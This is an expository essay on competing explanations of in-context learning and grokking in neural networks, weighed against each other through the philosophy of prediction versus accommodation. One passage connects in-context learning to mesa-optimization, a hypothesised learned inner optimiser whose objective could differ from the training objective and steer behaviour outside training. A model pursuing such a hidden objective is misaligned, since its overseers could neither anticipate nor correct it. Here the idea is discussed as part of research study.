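If the head's weights produce the query x_q, the keys xᵢ and the values (η/N)yᵢ, the two expressions are the same. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input 3 and η = 0.4, the head outputs 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. A model whose slope has moved from 0 to 2 would also predict 6, but here none of the network's weights have changed.

The head can also replace each label yᵢ with the remaining error, yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ, and the next layer takes a gradient step on that error. K layers can therefore perform K steps.

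This proves that a transformer could work this way. To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the average of the trained and hand-built weights performed as well as either set alone, which is strong evidence that training had found the same construction.

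The evidence is weaker for deeper networks, which did better than plain gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues added a correction to the inputs at each step and tuned its strength. For five layers, this took ten additional parameters and gave a nearly perfect match, but a match is weaker evidence when the algorithm has been tuned to produce it. The agreement was also worse when the networks used the softmax and normalisation of a standard transformer.

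Akyürek and colleagues found that the best description of a transformer depended on its depth. One-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Models of two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those of eight or more to ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without a penalty. They also trained probes, small auxiliary networks that read intermediate quantities from a transformer's hidden states. The vector Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the estimated w around layer 12. Gradient descent and an exact solution both use Xᵀy to compute w, so this order fits either.

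Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to GPT language models. They argue that attention turns the examples into "meta-gradients" and applies them to the model, so that a prompt acts like a brief, temporary round of training. They support this with a mathematical correspondence between attention and gradient descent, and with similarities in behaviour between prompted and retrained models on real tasks.

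### The parts: induction heads and task vectors

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olsson and colleagues (2022) traced most of transformers' in-context learning to induction heads, which form at the same time as training loss falls sharply. Muşat and colleagues trained two-layer attention networks to label an item using a list of item–label pairs. The trained networks relied on three learned connections: one for each of the induction circuit's two attention steps, and one that passed the retrieved label to the output.

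They also proved that in a simplified version starting from zero weights, training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large the network. In practice, only the three that make up the induction head grew. When they froze the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner.

Todd and colleagues (2023) and Hendel and colleagues (2023) located a different part in large language models, a vector that represents the task shown in the prompt. Todd and colleagues computed their "function vector" by averaging the outputs of a small set of attention heads over prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. Adding it to the model's hidden state on a prompt with no examples often made the model perform the task. Hendel and colleagues got a similar effect by moving a hidden state from one prompt to another. These experiments show where the model represents the task, but not how it inferred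 the task. The vector could encode the concept that the prompt made most probable, or the result of several gradient steps.

Explanations that cite a network's components apply only to networks that have those components. The LSTMs that Xie and colleagues trained learn in context but have no attention heads, so induction heads cannot be necessary for in-context learning in general.

### Why training produces the ability

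Chan and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data. They found that in-context learning emerged when there were many rare classes and when items came in bursts, so that an item seen recently was likely to appear again soon. Storing rare items in the weights is inefficient, and burstiness makes the recent context likely to contain the answer.

When Xie and colleagues trained networks on a single concept, adding examples to the prompt no longer improved accuracy. In-context learning also failed when they trained on random text, which contained every possible transition between tokens but no coherent documents. It failed again when the prompts came from concepts absent from training, so the networks had learned to choose among familiar concepts.

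Other experiments produced networks that do learn new tasks under some conditions. Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on varying numbers of regression problems. Networks trained on fewer than a certain number behaved as if only the training problems existed, while those trained on more used ridge regression, which also works on new problems. Singh and colleagues (2023) found in a classification task that the ability to learn new tasks can fade if training continues long enough.

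Wurgaft and colleagues tried to predict both effects from one formula. They used rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to an environment, given the learner's limitations. They trained transformers for N steps on D tasks drawn from a wider distribution, in regression, classification and urn settings. In the urn setting, each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball. The network sees balls drawn one at a time and predicts the next.

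There are two ideal ways to predict the next ball. A memorising predictor averages over the D urns used in training, weighting each by how well it fits the balls drawn so far. A generalising predictor averages over all possible urns, which gives each type a probability of (count of this type + 1) / (balls drawn + number of types). With eight types, three reds in the first four balls give red a probability of 4/12. The memorising predictor may give red a much higher probability if one of the training urns was mostly red.

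In the formula, the network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorising one is σ(η), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and

η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is its extra complexity, log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β). The researchers estimated K_M and K_G, the complexities of the two predictors, by compressing the code and data that each needs. The exponent α represents the diminishing value of further training.

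The complexity term dominates early in training, so the network favours the simpler, general predictor. The loss term grows with N and eventually wins, which is why the general ability fades. The switch comes at η = 0, after

N* = [ΔK / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

steps. If α were one half, doubling ΔK would quadruple the wait. Additional tasks make the memorising predictor more complex, so with enough of them the general ability outlasts any normal training run.

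Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula's three parameters, α, β and γ, to the outputs of trained networks at some values of N and D, then compared the formula with the networks at other values too. Across 72 maps of N and D that varied in network width, prompt length and task size, the mean R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 for regression. In classification the formula agreed with the network 92% of the time, and for urns the rank correlation was 0.97. An earlier method that fits the weights separately at every point would need over 900 parameters for many of these maps.

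The formula also predicts that the time to the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The urn networks followed this prediction except at the last two observed switches, where they moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicts. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a declining learning rate for these runs because it brought the networks closer to the predicted path, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence for the formula. So far, the formula has been compared with the networks' behaviour only on sequences from the training tasks and in settings where two predictors suffice.

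Its order is the reverse of grokking, in which memorisation comes first. In modular addition, memorisation and the general rule both fit the training data, so ΔL is close to zero and the formula would favour the general rule from the start. The formula has no term for how quickly training can reach each solution, and the circuit-efficiency account of grokking depends on that difference in speed.

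### A test for real conflict

Explanations are rivals only if they predict different results for at least one possible experiment, which can change the prompt, the training data or the network. If nobody can name such an experiment, the explanations are compatible, at least until someone states them more precisely. For each explanation, the table gives a result that would count against it.

| Account | Question it answers | A result that would count against it |
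|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference over tasks | What the model computes | Predictions that no fixed prior over tasks could produce |
| Gradient descent in the forward pass | By what procedure | Successive layers do not bring predictions closer to those of successive gradient steps |
| Induction heads | By which parts | The ability survives when an experimenter removes the heads |
| Function and task vectors | By which parts | Moving the vector to another prompt does not bring the task with it |
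| Properties of the training data | Why training produces it | The ability appears just as readily without those properties |

Copying and gradient descent are compatible explanations. The derivation above assumed that each input and its label share one position, but most prompts present them as separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, and it matched one gradient step, not two. Just before the network's performance jumped, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. They concluded that the first layer copies input and label into one place and the second takes the gradient step. If so, disabling the first layer should ruin the predictions, which the copying explanation also implies.

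The two explanations conflict if the copying claim is that in-context learning consists entirely of induction heads copying labels. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, such a head can return only 2, 4 or a weighted average of the two, because softmax weights are positive and sum to one. Gradient descent can return 6. A prompt whose correct answer lies outside the range of its labels therefore distinguishes the two claims.

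The test can also show that a dispute is about words. Raventós and colleagues called the ridge solution non-Bayesian, because the ideal predictor for their training data would give weight only to the training problems. Wurgaft and colleagues call it Bayesian with respect to the wider distribution those problems came from. Both groups expect the network to output the ridge prediction, so no experiment on its outputs can decide which label is right.

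The same groups do disagree about what happens when training continues with a large number of tasks. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Raventós and colleagues claim that the network then only gets closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula instead implies a slow drift towards the memorising predictor. When they extended training on the urn task, this drift appeared even at high task diversity, which counts against the earlier claim. The dispute may have little practical importance when the number of tasks is very large, because the two predictors then give almost identical outputs. ΔL approaches zero, and the formula allows the time to memorisation to become infinite.

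### What hangs on the answer: learned inner optimisation

Von Oswald and colleagues connect their result to "mesa-optimization", a term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for when training produces a network that itself runs an optimiser. While the network processes its input, this inner optimiser would optimise for an objective that nobody specified. This interests AI safety researchers because that objective could differ from the training objective and still guide the network in situations that training did not cover.

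In the regression networks, the inner objective is a harmless one, squared error on the examples in the prompt. Calling a single layer an "optimiser" also adds nothing that an experiment could detect. The layer's output is a sum of labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one, and this description fits every input exactly as well as "one gradient step" does.

The claim also predicts how the layer behaves when its step is repeated. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer to run once, then applied it repeatedly with damped updates. The loss kept falling, as it did for gradient descent with the same damping. They also fed the trained layer larger inputs than any it had seen. Its error rose steeply. So did the error of gradient descent, which overshoots on larger inputs because they had tuned its learning rate for inputs between −1 and 1. Knowing the procedure thus made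 it possible to predict where this network would fail. Whether the same holds for language models depends on their much bolder hypothesis that in-context learning in those models emerges through similar mechanisms. Their experiments used small networks and simple regression problems, and they expected the results to explain only a limited part of the process.

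## How much credit an explanation earns for facts it was built to fit

When an explanation of grokking agrees with the best-known facts about it, the reason is usually that researchers built the explanation to fit those facts, which is called accommodation. A novel prediction concerns a fact that nobody used in building the explanation. Many scientists feel that a successful novel prediction counts for more than accommodation, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1840s about whether it does. If it does, the few explanations of grokking that predicted something new deserve extra credit.

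### Whether the order of theory and evidence matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill answered that such successes mainly impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later explained why prediction might look more powerful than it is. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason and the data together make the case strong. Without such a reason, a hypothesis gets no extra support from having been proposed first.

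Imre Lakatos gave prediction a much larger role. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters keep and a surrounding set of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when the data disagree. A programme makes progress if its adjustments predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared, so a fact's value as evidence could depend on when it was discovered. Astronomers already knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein explained it with general relativity, and it seems wrong to give the theory no credit for that.

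Elie Zahar and John Worrall replaced the date condition with use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. On Zahar's account, Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity, so the orbit supports the theory. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that whether the theory or the evidence came first matters in itself. Critics object that use-novelty still makes support depend on a researcher's private history. If two researchers publish the same formula, one after fitting it to data and the other after deriving it from first principles, it is odd for the same data to support one copy more than the other.

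The strictest view is that facts used to build a theory give it no support. Ronald Giere argued for this on the grounds that those facts could not have refuted the theory. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, replacing each one, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. She built her hypothesis from the data, yet the data support it very well.

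However, the urn example assumes that every draw has the same chance of producing a black ticket, and the draws themselves do little to support that assumption. Explanations of grokking have the same problem. If the weight-norm account is right, a few training runs give a good estimate of w_c, the norm at which a network generalises best, but those runs are poor evidence that the account is right.

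Patrick Maher's thought experiment is the best argument that predicting facts counts for more than fitting known ones. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone trusts the second person's last prediction more. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. Worrall replies that even here it doesn't matter scientifically when the results became known, because someone reciting them would have matched them however the coins had fallen, whereas someone guessing had one chance in 2⁹⁹ of getting all 99 right.

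### Why fitting can weaken the evidence

Even if dates don't matter in themselves, evidence that an explanation was built to fit often seems weak. Peter Lipton, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, traced this to the researcher's motives. A researcher who knows what result her theory must produce has a reason to bend the theory, or the assumptions around it, to fit that result. She can't do this for a result she doesn't know. This concern is most serious for explanations that their proponents state in words and can extend freely. It is less serious for a formula that follows from a few stated assumptions, since anyone can check the derivation.

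Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem with accommodation, or building a theory to fit known facts, to overfitting. A flexible theory can capture the accidents of one data set and therefore do worse on the next. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when researchers fail to guard against this. Wurgaft and colleagues did guard against it when they fitted three parameters at some training settings and checked their formula at others. The argument applies best to quantitative explanations. It is also limited in this field, because held-out runs of the same small transformer on the same addition table can't show whether an explanation works for other models or tasks.

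In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Deborah Mayo judges evidence by the severity of the test. Data support a hypothesis if they fit it and would very probably have fitted worse had the hypothesis been false. Howson's urn example meets this standard, since a large sample would almost never contain 30% black tickets if the true share were 60%. Outsiders can apply the standard without knowing what the researchers had in mind, so it is the most useful of the three criteria for reading papers. But applying it requires knowing how networks would behave if the explanation were false, and in deep learning people often don't know that.

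According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Peter Achinstein argues that how the evidence was selected can explain the apparent advantage of prediction. If a researcher picked a training curve from hundreds because it matched the theory, the curve is weak evidence even if the theory came first.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how these arguments fit together. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that five explanations of grokking, A to E, each start with a probability of 0.2. Researchers find that stronger weight decay shortens the delay, a result to which every explanation gave a probability of 0.9. To update, multiply each starting probability by 0.9 and divide by the total:

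(0.2 × 0.9) / (5 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.2.

The result may be important, and it would have counted against any explanation that failed to predict it. But all five predicted it, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

Another experiment has a result with probability 0.7 under A and 0.1 under each of the others. The probability of A becomes

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64,

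and each of the others falls to about 0.09.

This calculation contains no dates, which supports those who deny that timing matters. Accommodation affects it through the probability of 0.1 that B gave the result. Suppose that B has an adjustable setting with ten equally plausible values, each of which implies a different result. Before the experiment, B gave the actual result a probability of 0.1. Afterwards, its supporters choose the matching value, and this fitted version of B implies the result with certainty. If they give the fitted version all of B's starting probability of 0.2, B rises to 0.5 and overtakes A, which gets 0.35. But the fitted version was one of ten, so its starting probability was 0.02, and the correct calculation again gives B about 0.09.

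If A's supporters had known the result all along but derived it without adjusting anything, A would still deserve its 0.64. In practice, someone has to judge afterwards how many other results an explanation could have been made to fit, and people who already know the result tend to underestimate that number. A prediction made in advance removes the need for this judgement, which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

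### Prime numbers as a theory of two phenomena

In the prime-number parody by Jeffares and van der Schaar, the count of prime weights follows test performance both in grokking and, as networks get larger, in double descent. The parody meets several standards that researchers commonly apply to real explanations. Anyone can compute the count without the test labels, and one theory covers two puzzles that people usually study separately.

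The prime count follows the curves in both cases because it depends on properties of the weights that change anyway. In grokking, it is a proxy for the size of the weights. In double descent, Jeffares and van der Schaar plot the total number of primes, so a larger network also has more weights to count. Many other quantities that depend on the size and number of the weights would have followed the same curves. The agreement was therefore very likely whether or not primes matter, so by Mayo's standard it is almost no test of the explanation.

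This shows that it is easy to find a quantity that follows test accuracy in runs that researchers have already seen, but some of these quantities also survive interventions. Removing the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified destroyed their network's ability to add. The prime count fails this kind of test. In a network whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, an experimenter can multiply the weights and the bias leading into a unit by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10. The network's answers stay the same, but the number of primes will generally change, so the count can't be what determines accuracy. The weight norm changes too, which is a problem for the claim that a network's norm at a given moment determines its accuracy, but not for the claim that weight decay guides training.

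Jeffares and van der Schaar judge the prime theory by its usefulness. They call it technically true, since the count of prime weights does follow the curves, but a method based on it would penalise or reward prime weights, which they call a dead end. Usefulness is a separate standard from confirmation. An explanation of grokking could pass many severe tests on modular addition and still be of no use to anyone who trains larger networks.

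### The dispute over learning speeds

In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) propose that both phenomena occur because networks learn different patterns at different speeds, and that the same framework applies whether researchers vary training time or network size. From this they derived and demonstrated "model-wise" grokking, in which the delayed improvement appears as the network gets larger.

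A critic complained that the idea restates the observation, because grokking just is the late arrival of a general pattern, and the framework doesn't determine which patterns are faster to learn or why. The critic compared it to explaining that bricks fall because it is in their nature to move towards the ground. The authors agreed that they had not explained everything, but they thought the framing was useful because it makes grokking and double descent instances of the same thing, much as someone who has seen bricks and rocks fall might conclude that objects fall.

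The reply is fair, since a generalisation can be wrong in ways that a description of one case cannot. How much credit a generalisation deserves depends on what it predicts about new cases, and the critic had a stronger objection on this point. Larger networks usually learn faster and generalise better after the same number of updates, so one would expect something like model-wise grokking even without the framework. The authors agreed that this seemed right and thought nothing in their paper contradicted it. Model-wise grokking was a new observation, but it was about as probable without the framework as with it, so it is very weak evidence for the framework.

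Part of the complaint also applies to the circuit-efficiency account, which requires the general circuit to form slowly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, list the cause of this slowness as an open question. Varma gave a partial answer in an interview with AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. A network can memorise each example independently, so every small step helps. A general circuit has several parts that are useful only together, so training strengthens each part quickly only once the others have grown. Growth is therefore slow at first and then rapid, but this doesn't explain why training pushes towards the general circuit at all while every part is still weak.

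### How ungrokking and semi-grokking follow from circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues are better known for predicting two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. In their theory, weight decay favours whichever circuit needs the smaller weight norm to produce a given logit. They asked how the norms the circuits need compare as D, the number of training examples, changes.

Only the memorising circuit needs more weight for each added example, so its weight decay penalty should rise with the training set size, D, while the general circuit's penalty stays the same. With a handful of examples, the memorising circuit should have the smaller penalty. At some critical size, D_crit, the two penalties should be equal. Stronger weight decay increases both penalties in proportion, so D_crit should not depend on its strength.

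If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset smaller than D_crit, memorising becomes more efficient, so the network should shift back to it and lose its accuracy on questions outside the subset. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking. It is a specific case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old abilities during later training. Forgetting typically involves training on new examples, but here the experimenter only removes some. Accuracy should also collapse around a particular subset size, and its final level should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

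What happens when D is close to D_crit depends on how logits grow with the weights. Let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the general and memorising circuits, and P_G and P_M the norms that they need at strength 1. Both circuits give the right answer on training examples, so the training loss depends on the sum w_G + w_M. If multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ, then reaching strength w takes a norm of w^(1/κ) times P. For a given sum, training should minimise

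P_G² · w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² · w_M^(2/κ).

If κ is greater than 2, each additional unit of strength adds less to the weight-decay penalty than the one before, so putting all the strength into one circuit minimises the penalty. If κ is less than 2, each additional unit adds more, so the network should use both circuits. With P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2, the values in Varma and colleagues' simulation of grokking, the penalty is lowest when the general circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising one. If P_G and P_M are equal instead, the circuits are equally strong, and the network should show semi-grokking, in which test accuracy improves late, as in grokking, but only to a middling level.

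The theory doesn't fix κ for a real network, so it would have been consistent with semi-grokking occurring or not occurring. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that semi-grokking is "not strictly implied". Ungrokking was a riskier prediction, because a grokked network that kept its test accuracy after further training on a very small subset of the data would have contradicted the theory.

### What the experiments found

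Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To measure the norm that memorising requires for a given logit, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To measure the norm that the general circuit requires, they trained networks on large data sets and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had described. The memorising networks needed a larger norm as the data set grew, while the general networks needed the same norm at every size. The measurements varied a lot between random starting points, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

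In the ungrokking experiment, a network was first trained on the full addition table until it answered everything correctly, then trained further on only a small subset. Final test accuracy fell sharply from near-perfect to near zero as the subset got smaller, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay overlapped almost completely. In the same experiment on nine other tasks, including operations on rearrangements of objects, accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly zero. In most of those cases, the drop came at the same subset size whatever the weight decay.

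Semi-grokking was much harder to produce. The time to generalise rises extremely fast as the data set shrinks, and D_crit is well below any size at which researchers had previously shown grokking. D_crit also varies with the random starting point. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 data set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended in semi-grokking, one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then jumped to 100%.

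These runs are weaker evidence than the ungrokking curves. Six in 200 is a small share, although Varma and colleagues expected the balance to be rare and published every run. They also guess that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, accuracy is middling only while a network slowly shifts from one general circuit to a more efficient one, and the mixture the theory describes as an end point may be rare or absent.

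The two experiments also give different values of D_crit. Networks trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If D_crit depended only on the efficiency of the circuits, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. They have some independent support for this. Networks that began with a general circuit always ended with a lower training loss than networks that began with random weights, so the latter had missed a better solution.

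The theory did worse quantitatively. Varma confirmed on AXRP that it does not predict the value of D_crit. Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the paper, has since written that the group expected a power law between a circuit's norm and its logits, as in the formula with κ, and that nearly all the evidence seemed to contradict it. The theory's successes are therefore qualitative. It predicted that ungrokking would happen and which variable would not affect it, but failed to predict where it would happen or by how much.

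Varma and colleagues consider the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since other groups have seen grokking without it. They suggest that gradient descent may also have a regularising effect, which adds to that of weight decay. In Lakatos's terms, this adjusts an auxiliary assumption to protect the core. Zahar distinguished adjustments that predict nothing new from those whose new predictions nobody has confirmed. This adjustment does make a prediction. Varma agreed with AXRP's interviewer that a network that groks without weight decay should also ungrok when trained further on a dataset below some critical size. If such networks kept their accuracy after further training on tiny subsets, the adjustment would fail.

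### Whether the rival explanations predict ungrokking too

Varma and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other explanation that had led to such surprising predictions that were later confirmed. Their claim is about what researchers had published, but how much ungrokking favours their theory depends on what rival theories imply, including implications nobody had worked out.

Varma told AXRP that ungrokking counts against two of the rival explanations of grokking. If grokking consists only of finding good representations, a grokked network already has them and should not lose them when it is trained further on fewer examples. If the updates wander at random until they reach a general solution, there is no particular reason that removing examples would make them leave it. A defender could reply that random updates might wander away again. Shah answers that grokked networks would then ungrok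 even with the data unchanged, and theirs did not, although the group often trained them for much longer than grokking had taken.

The slingshot and weight-norm accounts don't clearly imply anything about ungrokking. Shah thinks it is normal for a partial theory to cover some questions and not others, and it would be wrong to treat the lack of a prediction as a failed prediction. In the numerical example, an explanation that makes no prediction should get whatever probability ungrokking had without it. That probability was probably not tiny, because researchers had known since 1989 that networks forget.

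The complexity account is a more serious rival. A table of answers is simpler than a rule for addition when it has five entries, but not when it has five thousand. If regularisation pushes networks towards the simplest solution that fits the training data, a grokked network should return to the table when the data set becomes small enough, and the size at which this happens should not depend on the strength of regularisation. The weight-norm account makes the same prediction. If ungrokking had a probability of 0.7 under two of the five explanations in the invented example and 0.1 under the other three, observing it would raise the probability of those two to about 0.41 each. It would favour them over the rest but would not help to choose between them.

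Unequal convergence rates also imply a similar loss of accuracy. In the ridge regression that Xu and colleagues study, weight decay shrinks the weights along every direction that the training examples don't constrain. Removing examples leaves more directions unconstrained, so the weights along them decay and the test error rises. When weight decay is weak, its exact strength affects how long this takes but hardly changes the final test error. A linear model without competing circuits should therefore show both the loss of accuracy and its independence from the strength of weight decay.

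The linear model doesn't obviously produce a sharp drop in accuracy at one data set size, because its error should grow gradually as examples are removed. But the sharpness may partly come from the choice of measure. Varma and colleagues found that test accuracy changes abruptly with the balance between the two circuits, while the ratio of the circuits' logits changed steadily with the size of the data set over six orders of magnitude. The direct measurements of norm in memorising and generalising networks are more distinctive evidence than the drop in accuracy, since the linear model has no circuits whose norms could diverge.

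### Later work near the critical size

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report grokking below the critical size. They trained a transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 113 with 35% of the data until it grokked, then used it as a teacher for a second network working modulo 107. In this technique, called distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. With 20% of the data, networks without a teacher had not generalised after 30,000 updates, with or without weight decay. Networks with a teacher generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while their weight norm was rising.

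This result doesn't clearly refute the threshold, because the two groups mean different things by it. Singh and colleagues put the critical size at 25% because their networks did not grok with that much data or less in runs of at most 30,000 updates. Varma and colleagues' network with 1,532 examples, 12% of its table, generalised after about 18 million updates. At 20%, the students had about 2,290 examples, more than in any of the semi-grokking runs. The general circuit may already have been the more efficient one at that size, and the networks without a teacher may have needed much more time. A teacher also supplies information that the bare answers lack, which the theory doesn't cover. The result does add to the evidence that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm, at least in a student with a teacher.

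*Grokking Explained* (2025) questions whether the size of the data set is the right variable. In artificial classification tasks whose classes contain subclasses, it attributes grokking to differences between the training and test distributions. Smaller training sets made grokking stronger, but large differences between the distributions still produced it with 4,000 and 5,000 samples. The paper presents this as evidence against the assumption that grokking needs small data sets. Circuit efficiency does not depend on that assumption, since it requires only that the data set exceed D_crit. The finding matters more for interpreting the ungrokking experiment, because removing random examples from the addition table changes both the size of the training set and how well it represents the whole table. Shrinking the training set while keeping every number equally frequent would partly separate these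 two effects.

Varma and colleagues describe D_crit as marking a phase transition. Physicists use the term for a change that becomes sharper in a predictable way as the system grows, and they test for it by comparing systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies this method to grokking. Varma and colleagues used the modulus 113 for all their modular tasks, so their ungrokking curves for those tasks can't show whether the drop would sharpen on larger tables.

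## Why tests in toy settings often fail to separate explanations

Most tests between explanations of grokking use a small addition table, and most tests between explanations of in-context learning use linear regression. Researchers can analyse networks completely in these toy settings, but their tests often fail to favour one explanation over another, although two tests in linear regression did better. The tests fail for one of four reasons. Two explanations may make nearly the same predictions in the setting. A quantity that changes when the network starts to generalise may be mistaken for the cause of generalisation. The experimenter may have changed several supposed causes at once. Or a proof may show what a network could compute but not what trained networks do compute.

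### Explanations that coincide in linear regression

In the regression task that Akyürek and colleagues used, the Bayesian estimate of the weight vector w is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise and τ² that of each entry of w. This follows from Bayes' rule if both are Gaussian with mean 0. The rule multiplies the prior probability of w by the probability of the labels given w. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the product is

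−(1/2σ²) · [ ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖² ].

This ridge regression minimises the expression in brackets. Because that expression is quadratic in w, the distribution of w given the examples is also Gaussian, so its mean is its most probable value. Averaging over every possible w therefore gives the same prediction as solving one ridge regression, and no experiment on the network's outputs can separate the two explanations.

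Gradient descent that stops early gives nearly the same answer as ridge regression. Suppose it starts from w = 0 and takes k steps at rate η on the average squared error. Along a direction in which the examples have variance s, each step closes a fraction ηs of the gap to the weight that fits the examples best. After k steps, gradient descent has recovered a share 1 − (1 − ηs)^k of that weight, while ridge regression recovers s/(s + μ), where μ is the penalty divided by the number of examples. The table compares ten steps at rate 0.1 with ridge regression at μ = 0.5.

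| Variance of the examples along the direction | Share recovered by gradient descent | Share recovered by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Suppose the examples vary along only two directions, with variances 1 and 0.01, and the best-fitting weight is 1 along both. A typical new input has a component of about 1 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. Gradient descent predicts 0.652 for this input and ridge regression predicts 0.669, a gap that a trained network's errors could easily hide. For an input with no component along the first direction and a component of 10 along the second, a hundred times the usual size, gradient descent predicts 0.10 and ridge regression predicts 0.20. With these data, the two methods can be distinguished only on unusual test inputs. Data with many directions of intermediate variance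 would separate them better.

Average error is an even weaker test. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared gradient descent with very small steps to ridge regression, setting the penalty μ to one over the total training time (the step size times the number of steps). They proved that gradient descent's expected error in estimating the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, whatever the inputs. If both methods are tuned as well as possible, the ratio is at most 1.22 on average over tasks. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) reports simulations with 40 examples and 100 features. When the penalty was too weak, gradient descent stopped at the right time had about the same error as the best ridge regression.

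Ali and colleagues also proved that each step of gradient descent gives the exact solution of a regression whose penalty differs between directions. In the example above, the penalty is 0.54 along the direction of variance 1 and 0.99 along the direction of variance 0.01. Ten steps of gradient descent are therefore exactly Bayesian inference with a prior that expects smaller weights in directions where the inputs vary less. Gradient descent can always be described as Bayesian in this way, but the prior depends on the inputs in the prompt. An experimenter can use this dependence by changing the inputs' variance along each direction from one prompt to the next.

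Changing the length of the prompt also separates the two explanations. With the same noise and prior, μ falls from 0.5 with ten examples to 0.125 with forty. Along the direction of variance 1, the Bayesian answer then recovers 0.89 of the weight, while ten gradient steps on the average error still recover 0.65.

### Measures that change along with test accuracy

When a network groks, many of its properties change at around the same time as its test accuracy. A change at that moment therefore isn't enough to show that a property belongs to the general solution, let alone that it caused the network to find that solution. For example, the prime count of Jeffares and van der Schaar tracks test accuracy without causing it. Timing can still rule out some causes, because a change that comes after the jump in accuracy can't have caused it.

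Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, made this check for effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a matrix uses. The calculation starts from the matrix's singular values σᵢ, which measure how strongly it acts along each direction. Dividing each σᵢ² by the sum of all of them gives a share pᵢ, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.4. The work is a single-author preprint from July 2026, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

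Truong trained two-layer networks without attention on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Each run lasted 200,000 updates and held the weight norm at a fixed multiple of the norm that an unconstrained network reaches when it groks. When test accuracy first reached 90% (the transition), the effective rank of the embeddings was typically 3 to 5 times its final value. The exception was the addition network with the smallest norm, which reached only about 99% accuracy. Its rank fell only from 46 at the transition to 42 at the end, while the rank of the network with a 5% larger norm fell from 48 to 12. Comparing the two at the transition would have suggested that their solutions were equally complex. In a transformer, the rank at the transition was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

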